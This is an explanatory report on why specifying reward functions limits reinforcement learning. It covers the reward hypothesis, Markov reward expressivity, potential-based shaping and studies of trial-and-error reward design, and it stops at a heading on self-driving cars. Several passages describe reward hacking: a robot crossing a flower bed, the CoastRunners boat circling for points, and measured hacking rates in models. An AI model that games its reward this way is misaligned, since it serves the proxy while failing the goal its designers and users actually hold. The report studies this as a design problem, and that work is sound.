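# Reward specification as a limit on scaling reinforcement learning

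## What is a reward function, and what does it mean to specify one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward, a numerical score. Engineers have used it to train programs that play Go or race simulated cars, to control robots, and to adjust the behaviour of large language models. In each case, someone first had to choose a reward function, the rule that gives the learner a number for each step or each finished attempt. Roy's doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Polytechnique Montréal, 2024), uses "reward specification" to mean providing a learner with such a function. In this report, the term covers any method of turning the true objective, what the designer actually wants, into a reward function. Roy counts this among the hardest parts of applying reinforcement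 learning outside the laboratory. Some researchers go further and call it the limit on how far the method can scale.

### The learning loop

Suppose a robot delivers parcels on a university campus. At each time step it is in some state, which includes its position, its battery charge, what its cameras show, and whether it still carries the parcel. It takes an action, such as turning left or braking. The state then changes, partly by chance (a cyclist may cross the path), and the reward function returns a number. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each available action in each state. Training starts with a policy that does little better than chance. The robot or a simulated copy of it makes many attempts, and training shifts the policy towards the actions that led to more reward.

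"More reward" means more over the whole attempt. The sum of the rewards is the return, and most methods discount it, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. Written out term by term, the standard objective in Roy's thesis is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, and $r_t$ is the number that the reward function returns at step $t$, given the state and the action taken in it. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ means an average over the policy's attempts, which vary by chance. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest $J$.

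Suppose the robot gets 100 for reaching the right door and −1 for every step before that, with $\gamma = 0.99$. A delivery after 50 steps has a return of about 21, because discounting shrinks the 100 to 60.5 and the step penalties come to 39.5. A shortcut across a flower bed takes 30 steps and has a return of about 48, so training will favour the shortcut. The learning has worked correctly, but the designer wanted the flowers intact and left them out of the reward. A reward that differs from the true objective in this way is called a proxy reward, and behaviour that scores well on the proxy but badly on the true objective is called reward hacking.

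The discount factor also helps specify the task. By Roy's rule of thumb, a learner effectively looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, which is 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the same 50-step delivery has a return of −9.4, hardly better than the −10 of a robot that never moves.

Standard methods are single-objective, meaning that they maximise one number. A single number ranks all policies from worst to best. The delivery company, however, wants fast deliveries, calm pedestrians and a battery that lasts. If it scored these separately, one policy might be faster and another gentler around pedestrians, and the company could not tell from the scores alone which was better. Someone therefore has to combine these goals into a single reward before training begins, most often as a weighted sum.

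The same terms apply to language models. The model is the policy, the text so far is the state, the next piece of text is the action, and the reward often arrives only once the answer is complete.

### A good reward, and good for which learner?

Specifying a reward is useful because the designer need not know how to do the task. Supervised learning, the more common kind of machine learning, needs examples paired with the right output. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to rate what the learner did, which is why, as Roy observes, the learner can end up better than any human, as it did at Go in 2016. But the reward then has to describe the whole task. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on using language models to design rewards, puts this most strongly, saying that the reward is the only task-specific signal in the objective, so the choice of reward "entirely determines the behavior that is learned".

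That is a little too strong. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that current algorithms come with no guarantee of finding the best policy, so a correct reward can still lead to the wrong behaviour. The working engineer's question becomes which reward will make this particular algorithm produce an acceptable policy. The formal version of the task, the reward design problem, has the algorithm built in. As *MLREF* sets it out, the problem has four parts: an environment, a set of candidate reward functions, a learning algorithm, and a fitness function $F$ that grades the finished policy. If $\pi_R$ is the policy that the algorithm produces from reward $R$, the task is to find

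$$R^* = \arg\max_{R} F(\pi_R)$$

*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) credits this formulation with leading researchers to treat the reward as something to search for rather than something fixed in advance. For the campus robot, $F$ would be the company's considered judgment after watching the robot work for a month. Nobody can compute that judgment millions of times during training, so the designer needs a substitute that a computer can evaluate.

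The choice of reward function that stands in for a task can greatly affect how well a policy learns it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports a run in which a language model wrote eight reward functions for a simulated robot arm that had to press a button. All eight passed a screening check, and each was then used to train a policy with the same algorithm for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst never succeeded.

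The same paper describes two ways a reward can fail. It can be easy to learn from but poorly matched to what the designer wants, or well matched but very hard to learn from. If the campus robot earned reward only at the right door, it might never get there by wandering at random at the start of training, and so would have nothing to learn from. The usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards for intermediate steps such as getting closer to the door, though the designer can get each of these wrong too.

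### The four stages of a project

Roy lists four stages in an applied project, in a chapter that reprints the 2021 paper:

1. Characterise the behaviour the system should show.
2. Write a reward function whose best policy is that behaviour.
3. Train a policy on it.
4. Evaluate whether the trained policy behaves as expected.

After the evaluation, the engineer usually has to rewrite the reward, and each rewrite requires another training run. Roy and colleagues, for example, tried seven possible weights for each penalty term in the reward for a navigation task with extra requirements. One penalty took 7 training runs, two took 49 and three took 343.

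Most published research, they write, addresses the training stage, taking a reward as given and looking for faster or more reliable ways to maximise it. Academic benchmarks encourage this because they come with the reward already written, and Roy remarks that many researchers have never had to specify one. The judgement isn't based on a count of papers, though it is hard to find anyone who disputes it. Research has since shifted somewhat towards reward design. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reimplements 14 published methods for automating the cycle Roy described, of proposing a reward, training on it, evaluating the result and revising the reward. According to the paper, researchers jokingly use the name "graduate student descent" for doing this by hand.

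### Mathewson's "Reward Problem"

In *The Reward Problem*, a position paper from a 2024 workshop, Mathewson separates two questions that he thinks researchers conflate. The first, which he calls the RL Problem, is how to maximise a given reward efficiently. The second, the Reward Problem, is where the reward comes from, who designs it, and how a loose idea of good behaviour becomes a signal that a learner can maximise. He thinks the field has spent far too little effort on the second.

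He argues from well-known successes. The reward for Go looks simple (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 otherwise), but the programmers still had to adopt a particular scoring rule because ordinary rules leave some rare endings unclear. For the video game Dota 2, OpenAI used a weighted combination of many game signals, chosen by people who knew the game well. When the team rewarded only winning and losing, training was about ten times slower. Sony's team, whose program beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo, repeatedly revised the reward after watching how the cars behaved.

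Each of these projects concerned one environment, which people had built and could reprogram. Mathewson considers a general-purpose agent, which will meet many environments and goals. If each needs its own reward, and each reward takes skilled human effort, the number of available designers limits the number of tasks. "We do not program the world", he writes, so the world has no ready-made reward either. He concludes that reinforcement learning will not work in the real world if every new environment first needs a hand-coded reward.

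Mathewson also answers objections, including the view that researchers should first study algorithms on simple, easily coded rewards. He replies that this steers effort towards kinds of reward that are rare in practice. The reply is fair, but he doesn't measure how much effort reward design takes or how fast it grows with the number of tasks. His weakest premise is that each task needs its own reward. He cites a system that learned from YouTube videos to score how well a 16-frame clip matches a goal stated in words, so that one learned reward served many tasks. His argument therefore counts against writing rewards by hand, as he intends, but leaves open whether other sources of reward do better. He expects rewards to keep coming from people, with better ways of converting their judgements into a signal.

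### Where rewards come from

Four sources are in use:

- A person writes the reward by hand, as in Cart Pole, a classic exercise where the score rises the longer a cart keeps a pole upright.
- A system learns the reward from people, typically by training a network (a reward model) to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer.
- A verifier computes the reward: a program such as a test suite or a proof checker examines the output and returns a number.
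- A language model supplies the reward, either by writing the code for it or by grading outputs directly.

Real projects mix ways of specifying a reward. *SpecRL* (2026) trains a model to write formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a piece of code should do. It uses a verifier to check them but still needs hand-written rules. A specification that is true of any program passes the verifier and could score higher than a serious attempt that fails, so one rule gives such empty specifications zero reward. Another gives zero reward to any answer that alters the original code.

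### Four claims in one word

According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the limit on reinforcement learning in practice is the quality of the signal the learner gets during training. Others call reward specification the bottleneck. Both phrasings conflate at least four claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

On one view, some goals cannot be expressed as a single reward. This contradicts the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising a sum of rewards. In the slides for the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto ask whether a single number is an adequate notion of a goal and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". If a goal cannot be expressed as a reward, more effort from the designer will not help.

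A different complaint is that even when a goal has a suitable reward, the reward is hard to write correctly. Roy and colleagues note that even if the hypothesis holds, nothing guarantees that the reward is simple, and it may be too complex for people to find by intuition. Designers write a reward with certain situations in mind, and the learner then ends up in others, as in the flower bed example. Care and better tools can reduce such mistakes, but both take effort.

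The claim most relevant to scaling is that small errors in a reward grow under optimisation pressure, meaning how thoroughly training searches for high-reward behaviour. A capable robot may quickly find a shortcut that a clumsy one would never discover. Roy writes that rewards appear to become harder to design as algorithms become more capable. But *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that larger models hacked their rewards less often than smaller ones in its experiments, though the best combination of a large model, an improved reward and clean data still had a hacking rate of 11.9%. Model size is only one part of optimisation pressure, alongside training time and freedom of action, and these may not all affect hacking in the same direction.

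Finally, Mathewson worries about labour, because each new task requires fresh specification work. This could be true even for a designer who never made a mistake. If the delivery company expands from the campus into a hospital, somebody has to work out what counts as good behaviour in a corridor full of trolleys, and then do the same for the next building.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, a reward model trained once on many people's judgements might save the company from writing a hospital reward, but it would also contain errors nobody had identified, and training would push the agent to exploit them.

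## Can every goal be written as a single reward?

Under the reward hypothesis, which Sutton stated in 2004, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the learner receives.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories and study mathematically which of these sets a reward can reproduce. A history is the record of everything the learner observed and did. Because histories depend partly on chance, the preferences also cover gambles, such as a 90% chance of a quick delivery and a 10% chance of a late one.

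### Five conditions on a goal

Four of their conditions come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s:

- Completeness: for any two options, a person prefers one or finds them equally good. Someone who would be just as happy with an apple as with a banana meets this condition. Someone who thinks justice and mercy cannot be compared does not.
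- Transitivity: preferences never run in a circle. Anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice must prefer tea to juice.
- Independence: mixing the same alternative into two options does not change which is better. Suppose one coin pays an apple on heads and another pays a banana, and both pay chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas must prefer the first coin, however the coins are weighted.
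- Continuity: for any three options, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. For someone who likes apples best and chocolate least, some chance of an apple rather than chocolate is worth the same as a certain banana.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if maximising average utility, where utility is a number $u$ assigned to each outcome. Here an outcome is a whole history $h$, so $u(h)$ scores a complete attempt.

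That already yields a reward of a kind. Let the reward for a step $t$ be the change in utility that it brings, given the history $h$ before it:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

The dot means "followed by". The sum of these rewards over an attempt is the utility of the full history minus that of the empty one, because the intermediate terms cancel. A reward that can depend on the whole past can therefore express any goal that meets the four conditions. But using such a reward requires storing and evaluating the whole past at every step, and Bowling and colleagues note that a learner or observer with limited memory may be unable to do this. Standard algorithms assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step.

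For a Markov reward, the preferences must also meet a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the difference in value between them, but only by a factor that depends on the step and not on the histories. In terms of utility,

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[\,u(A) - u(B)\,]$$

with $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. An hour's wait before dinner meets this condition if it makes every choice of dinner matter less by the same proportion. Now take someone who usually prefers fish to meat but, after fish at lunch, wants meat in the evening. The lunch has reversed the preference, and no factor between 0 and 1 can turn a positive difference into a negative one.

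The main result of Bowling and colleagues, the Markov Reward Theorem, is that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when there are a Markov reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$ such that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

and the better of two gambles is always the one with the higher average $u$. The formula follows from the fifth condition in one step: let $B$ be the empty history, give it utility 0, and define $r(t)$ as the utility of the step $t$ alone. Applying the formula repeatedly gives

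$$r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)\,r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)\,r(t_3) + \cdots$$

This is the usual discounted return, except that the discount may vary from step to step. If the discount is always 1, the return is the sum of the rewards. A discount of 0 marks the end of an attempt.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes the hypothesis as "axiomatically settled". That is a fair description of the mathematics, but people can still disagree about whether real goals meet the conditions.

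### Reasonable goals that break them

Suppose the company with the campus delivery robot holds that any chance of a serious injury outweighs any number of deliveries. This breaks continuity, because no gamble that includes an injury is as good as a slow but safe day. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show that a goal with one such "infinitely bad" outcome needs a reward made of two numbers. The learner compares policies on safety first and considers deliveries only to break a tie. Taken literally, this goal would keep the robot in its depot forever if staying there were even slightly safer. A company that sends robots out has accepted some trade-off between risk and deliveries, which a single-number reward can express.

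Budgets are harder to dismiss. Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an average can break independence. Suppose the company wants as many deliveries as possible on an average of at most 10 units of battery a day. Plan A makes 5 deliveries for 10 units. Plan B makes 8 for 12, which is over the limit, so the company prefers A. Now suppose the company flips a coin each day to choose between its plan and a light day of 1 delivery for 4 units. Plan A then averages 3 deliveries for 7 units, and plan B averages 4.5 for 8. Both are within the limit, so the company now prefers B.

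In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) ask whether objectives like these are reasonable goals that the axioms exclude, or unreasonable ones. Average budgets seem reasonable, since businesses set them all the time.

### Tasks with no Markov reward

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had earlier approached the question by way of behaviour. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learner, Bob, through a Markov reward. They define a task in three ways:

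- a set of acceptable policies, all of which must score higher than every other policy
- an ordering of policies from better to worse, which may leave some pairs unranked
- an ordering of histories of a fixed length, which could rank a safe arrival within thirty steps above a late one.

For each definition, they prove that some task in some environment has no suitable Markov reward. Their counterexamples are of two kinds.

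In the steady-state case, two policies differ only in a state that neither reaches. Alice accepts one and rejects the other, but both earn the same return under any reward. Bowling and colleagues answer that the two policies produce identical histories, so no preference about what happens could distinguish them. This argument is convincing as long as Bob stays in the same environment.

The entailment kind is more serious. Suppose a driver must keep left on two stretches of road or keep right on both. Let keeping left earn $L_1$ on the first stretch and $L_2$ on the second, and let keeping right earn $R_1$ and $R_2$. The acceptable trips earn $L_1 + L_2$ and $R_1 + R_2$, while the unacceptable ones earn $L_1 + R_2$ and $R_1 + L_2$. The two acceptable trips together earn the same as the two unacceptable ones together, so the acceptable trips cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones.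 Abel and colleagues give the similar task of always moving in the same direction on a grid. Such tasks break temporal γ-indifference because the right choice depends on an earlier one.

To see how often a goal cannot be written as a reward, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. They drew 200 sets for each setting, and in nearly every setting some sets had no suitable reward. Sets whose policies differed more from one another were less likely to have one. Designers do not pick their goals at random, so the experiment does not show how often they would run into the problem.

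The same paper gives algorithms that either build a suitable reward or report that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm works as follows:

1. List the "fringe", meaning every policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one action.
2. Compute how often each acceptable and each fringe policy visits each state, counting later visits for less.
3. Write each policy's return as a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, using those visit counts as weights.
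4. Ask a standard solver for rewards that give the acceptable policies equal returns and every fringe policy a lower one.

The algorithms run in polynomial time, so they stay practical as the numbers of states and actions grow, but they only work if rewards can be any real number. A version of the problem with only finitely many reward values is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

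The algorithms also need a full description of the environment. They can handle several environments at once, but Abel and colleagues prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. Alice therefore has to know which environments Bob will work in.

### Why the best policy is not enough

A simple reward can make any single deterministic policy optimal. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, so the reward can be 0 for that action and −1 for any other. Skalse and Abate (2024) include this construction in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* and conclude that, if a task is just a policy to be made optimal, the question of whether a reward can express it is "rather trivial". The construction is little use in practice, since the designer would already have to know the right action in every state.

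They therefore set a stricter test, in which the reward must rank all policies correctly. This is because training in a complex environment, such as robotics, rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also separate better imperfect policies from worse ones. Under the 0 and −1 scheme, a campus robot that makes one wrong move and drives into a pond can outrank one that takes ten harmless detours.

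Skalse and Abate study tasks with several objectives, risk-averse tasks, and what they call modal tasks. Most orderings in these three classes fail this test. When several objectives have to share a reward, only orderings that come from a weighted sum of the objectives pass.

The test may be stricter than a designer needs, because a reward that misorders two policies does no harm if training would never produce either of them. Skalse and Abate leave for further work the question of how much is lost by using the nearest Markov reward when no exact one exists.

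#### Avoiding risk

Suppose a cautious policy always earns a total reward of 5, while a bold one earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The bold policy averages 5.5, so standard training favors it, even though many people would choose the certain 5. Economists model this caution by applying a function that flattens out as the total grows. With a square root, for example, the cautious policy scores 2.24 and the bold one averages 1.66.

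Skalse and Abate prove that no second Markov reward can have a return equal to the square root of the original return when the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it almost always is in practice. Taking the square root keeps histories in the same order, but if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable histories in the same order, their returns can differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. Neither changes a choice between gambles, so replacing one such reward with the other would not make an agent more cautious.

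A cautious learner has to account for how much reward it has already collected. If its score is the square root of its total reward, going from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the score, but going from 100 to 101 adds only about 0.05. A Markov reward can't reflect this difference because it leaves out the running total.

The proof covers every conceivable sequence of steps, including many that cannot occur in a given environment. If paths branch but never rejoin, the current state determines the whole history, and the designer can still build the cautious reward. But the designer needs detailed knowledge of the environment to do this, and the reward may not produce the same behaviour in a different one.

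#### Always being able to return

Modal tasks concern what the learner could do as well as what it does. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". The learner need not return, but it must never enter a state from which it can't.

An ordinary reward can tell a robot to avoid places it can't return from, provided the designer knows the building. The designer finds every such place, such as the far side of a self-locking door, and penalizes entering it. In another building, the same kind of door may open from both sides and a stairwell may have no way back, so the penalties would have to change. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task, meaning one stated in terms of what is possible, has an equivalent Markov reward in any given environment. They also prove that no single Markov reward works in all environments, unless the task doesn't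 actually depend on what is possible.

They suggest that such instructions could make behaviour more robust. If a simulation underestimates some danger, a robot that learned to avoid risky states may be safer in the real world than one that learned only to avoid unsafe ones. They also sketch a way to train on modal tasks, though they did not build it. The learner would estimate how easily it could return to the start and use this estimate in its reward.

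This result and Abel and colleagues' result about pairs of environments are the two so far that bear most directly on scaling. A designer who knows the one environment a system will work in can often get around the limits of a Markov reward. As the range of environments widens, one fixed reward is less likely to suit them all.

### Adding memory, and what it costs

The usual reply to the counterexamples is to add information to the state. In the driving example, one extra bit recording the side used on the first stretch is enough, because the reward on the second stretch can then depend on that bit. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point to work that augments the state with a "stock", which lets a learner pursue goals such as keeping its return within a given range. Bowling and colleagues also repair a risk-averse example by enlarging the state.

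A reward machine is a systematic way to handle rewards that depend on history. It is a short list of stages with rules for moving between them, and the reward depends on the current stage as well as the current step. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that the machine keeps just enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov again, so standard algorithms work. In its mining example, the machine gives a reward of 1 at the end if the agent has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum.

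But memory makes learning harder, because one extra bit can double the number of states. If each step can turn out in ten ways, there are $10^{20}$ possible histories of 20 steps, far too many to learn about one by one. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the full history are a reasonable target for learning. Small memories also have limits. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) notes that ordinary reward machines cannot handle tasks that involve counting, and proposes an extended kind that can.

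Language models are a special case because the state is all the text so far. A reward for a finished answer can depend on every word in it, so counterexamples like the driving one rarely arise.

Some goals cannot be written as a single reward, even one that depends on the full history of an attempt. Suppose the company wants at least 95% of parcels to arrive on time and does not care about doing better. If each attempt scores higher when the parcel is on time, the average score will keep rising as punctuality improves beyond 95%. Subramani and colleagues use this kind of threshold to show that no function of individual histories can express every ordering of policies.

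Their paper compares 17 ways of stating an objective, checking for every pair whether one can express all the policy orderings that the other can. Four of the best known each have gaps:

| Way of stating the goal | What it scores | A goal it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Each step on its own, with later steps discounted | Keep to one side of the road, whichever it is |
| Reward machine | Each step, given a small memory of earlier ones | Never leave the campus, where any chance of leaving, however small, is total failure |
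| Linear temporal logic | Whether a whole attempt satisfies a logical formula, as simply true or false | A strict ranking of three policies when nothing is left to chance |
| Limit-average reward | The average reward per step in the long run | Do well at the start, when later behaviour is the same |

Subramani and colleagues conclude that none of the 17 formalisms is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. They assume a constant discount and policies without memory, so their results do not directly apply to the setting of the Markov Reward Theorem, where the discount can vary. Abel and Ho suggest that researchers have favoured the usual discounted sum partly because it is easy to compute with.

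### A reward that exists and a reward someone can find

All these theorems concern whether a suitable reward exists, but Bowling and colleagues also give a procedure for constructing one from preferences that meet their five conditions. It sorts single steps and two-step sequences from worst to best, searches for the odds at which each is exactly as good as a gamble between the best and the worst, and uses those odds to calculate the rewards and discounts. The procedure is considered efficient because its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of possible pairs of observation and action. But a camera with just 100 black-or-white pixels can produce about $10^{30}$ different images, and nobody can state preferences about them all.

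People's answers about their preferences would also have to be consistent. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people's choices often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people behave is separate from how they express their goals. Inconsistent choices therefore don't refute the theorem, but a designer usually has to learn the goal from what people say and choose. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward matches a person's preferences, and warns that the measure could mislead designers if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

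*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) lists three recurring failures in reward design: redundant terms, reward hacking, and weights that do not match people's preferences. The framework builds only linear rewards, which are weighted sums of measured outcomes. All three failures can occur even when a weighted sum would express the goal perfectly.

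## Why is a reward function hard to write by hand?

A reward is sparse if an agent receives it only for success, as when the campus robot gets a reward only at the right door. Such a reward stays close to what the designer wants, but an untrained robot rarely receives it. If a route requires ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time, a robot choosing at random completes it about once in a million attempts.

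A dense reward function also rewards intermediate steps. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* notes that designers mostly use dense rewards because current algorithms struggle with infrequent ones. But training maximises the total reward, which includes the rewards for intermediate steps, so these can change which policy is best.

### When a checkpoint is worth more than the finish

Suppose the robot earns 10 for finishing its route, which it can do at time step 9, and the designer adds a reward of 1 for passing a checkpoint along the way. With a discount of 0.99, the finish is worth $10 \times 0.99^9$, or about 9.1, at the start. The robot could instead circle past the checkpoint every four steps and collect 1 at steps 3, 7, 11 and so on. That is worth

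$$0.99^3 + 0.99^7 + 0.99^{11} + \dots = \frac{0.99^3}{1 - 0.99^4} \approx 24.6$$

Passing the checkpoint once on the way to the finish adds only 0.97 to the 9.1, so the policy that earns the most reward circles forever and delivers nothing.

The designer could raise the prize for finishing. At this discount, a prize above about 26 makes finishing the better choice. But if a colleague later trains the robot with a discount of 0.999, which gives later rewards more weight, circling is worth about 250 and becomes the best policy again.

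OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a learner the company trained on CoastRunners, a racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not directly for progress around it. The learner found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

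The OpenAI team used the game's own score as the reward instead of writing one. They assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark. The score had probably worked well enough for human players, who already intended to finish the race.

### Extra rewards that cancel out

Researchers had seen such loops before. A learner that earned rewards for riding a bicycle towards a goal had learned to ride in circles. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to reward intermediate steps without this risk. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which estimates how good it is to be there. A move from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra

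$$F = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of the original reward. Suppose the checkpoint has a potential of 5 and everywhere else has 0. Entering the checkpoint pays $0.99 \times 5 = 4.95$. Leaving costs 5, but one step later, so the discount brings that down to 4.95 as well. A visit earns nothing overall, and neither do a thousand visits.

The same thing happens along any path. The extra rewards for a whole attempt add up to

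$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots$$

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. This term depends on where the attempt starts, not on what the learner does, so every policy's average return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change. In the example, circling is now worth nothing and finishing is still worth 9.1.

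The shaping must use the learner's discount, and the policies must start from the same mix of states. If attempts end, the final state must have a potential of zero, because otherwise some of the extra reward is left over. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that the best policies stay the same even if the potentials are wrong or change during training.

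The method also needs a correct reward to start from, which is a much harder requirement to meet. It would not have made OpenAI's boat finish the race, because the original reward was the game score. Someone would first have had to write a reward for finishing.

The theorem also does not guarantee faster learning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* stresses that such results show only that shaping does not change the solution. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that adding the shaping rewards has the same effect as using the potentials to set the learner's initial estimates of each action's return. Good estimates help, but bad ones can slow learning. At a discount of 0.99, adding 100 to every potential lowers the reward for each ordinary step by 1. This does not change which policy is best, but *Improving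 the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that such shifts can make shaping more effective. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that the method sped up learning only marginally on a humanoid robot. Its main advantage there was that the designer did not have to scale the reward terms so carefully.

### Trial and error

Most designers adjust the reward values until the learner behaves as intended. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. Sutton and Barto's textbook advises designers to reward what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. Booth and colleagues point out that one of the book's own examples breaks this rule by adding a bonus for exploring.

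They used a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty to see what trial and error does to a reward. Food is in one corner and water in another, with walls in between. The learner has 200 steps and aims to spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it cannot eat while thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Under a good policy, the learner therefore stays at the food and leaves only to drink when it is thirsty. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

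Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 of these rewards, training ten learners on each under several settings. Which rewards performed best depended on the settings. The rankings of rewards at discounts of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning rate, which controls how far each experience shifts the learner's estimates, gave a correlation of 0.11. One reward produced about 5,000 to 20,000 hunger-free steps over a training run at a discount of 0.99, and 87,000 to 102,000 at 0.8.

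How well a handwritten reward worked also depended on the algorithm. Booth and colleagues trained four algorithms on each of 107 handwritten rewards. The rewards' performance had a correlation above 0.2 for only one of the six pairs of algorithms. The researchers describe rewards that suit one algorithm but not others as overfitted, like a model that does well on its training data and badly elsewhere. A team that changes algorithms may therefore have to redo its reward. Comparisons between algorithms also become unfair, because the reward may suit whichever one the designer used first.

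The 107 rewards came from a study of 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, 17 of them doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty, with a $10 bonus for anyone whose learner finished in the top ten. The researchers shrank the grid from 6×6 to 4×4 after the first 12 participants struggled.

Even so, 53% of the participants submitted a reward that failed to encode the task: in at least one layout, the policy that maximised it left the agent hungry for longer than necessary. Most of the rewards (83%) worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but many of these failed when the two were in opposite corners. The participants knew that the layout would vary, and there were only 12 layouts.

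Overfitting was common too. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward that gave 138,092 hunger-free steps with one algorithm in favor of a reward that gave 1,031 with the same algorithm. This participant may have been tuning for a different algorithm, so the choice was not necessarily bad at the time, but it would be bad for anyone who reused the reward.

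Although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward, which gives 1 for each step without hunger, 97% of the participants added some shaping.

### Scoring steps and adding them up

Booth and colleagues asked the participants to think aloud, and their comments suggest why so many rewards failed. Most participants (83%) decided how good each situation was and gave it a matching number. One gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered best, and −1 to being both, which they considered worst. They gave 0.3 to being only hungry and −0.35 to being only thirsty.

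These numbers are reasonable scores for single moments, but the algorithm adds them up. Suppose food and water are nine steps apart. The learner can eat for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, which earns 10. Walking to the water while hungry and thirsty earns −9, and walking back earns 2.7 if it does not get thirsty on the way. The total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 a step. Standing at the water and drinking earns up to 0.3 a step, so the best policy under this reward is to keep drinking and never eat.

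Only 30% of the participants mentioned rewards accumulating. One of them noticed this problem, remarking that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the learner at the water.

Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, found the same difficulty with a reward function of just three numbers, one each for the goal, lava and plain ground in a grid. The obvious choice is to give lava the lowest reward and the goal the highest. The researchers drew 1,000 random rewards that kept to this order, and 90.5% of them led to a policy that was worse than some other policy. The other policy did at least as well at every point in time, both at reaching the goal and at staying out of the lava, and did better at some point.

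For example, let lava pay −1, plain ground −0.9 and the goal 0. At a discount of 0.9, two more steps on plain ground cost 1.71, so falling into the lava is a cheap way out. Zhou and colleagues give a rule that prevents this:

$$r_{\text{lava}} < \frac{r_{\text{ground}}}{1-\gamma} < r_{\text{goal}}$$

The middle term is the return from wandering on plain ground forever, which here is −9, so the reward for lava would have to be below −9. The designer can apply the rule without knowing the layout of the grid, which is an advantage over tuning by hand. But the rule covers only tasks of reaching good states and avoiding bad ones, and it doesn't determine how much extra risk of lava to accept for a better chance of reaching the goal.

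### Published rewards for self-driving cars

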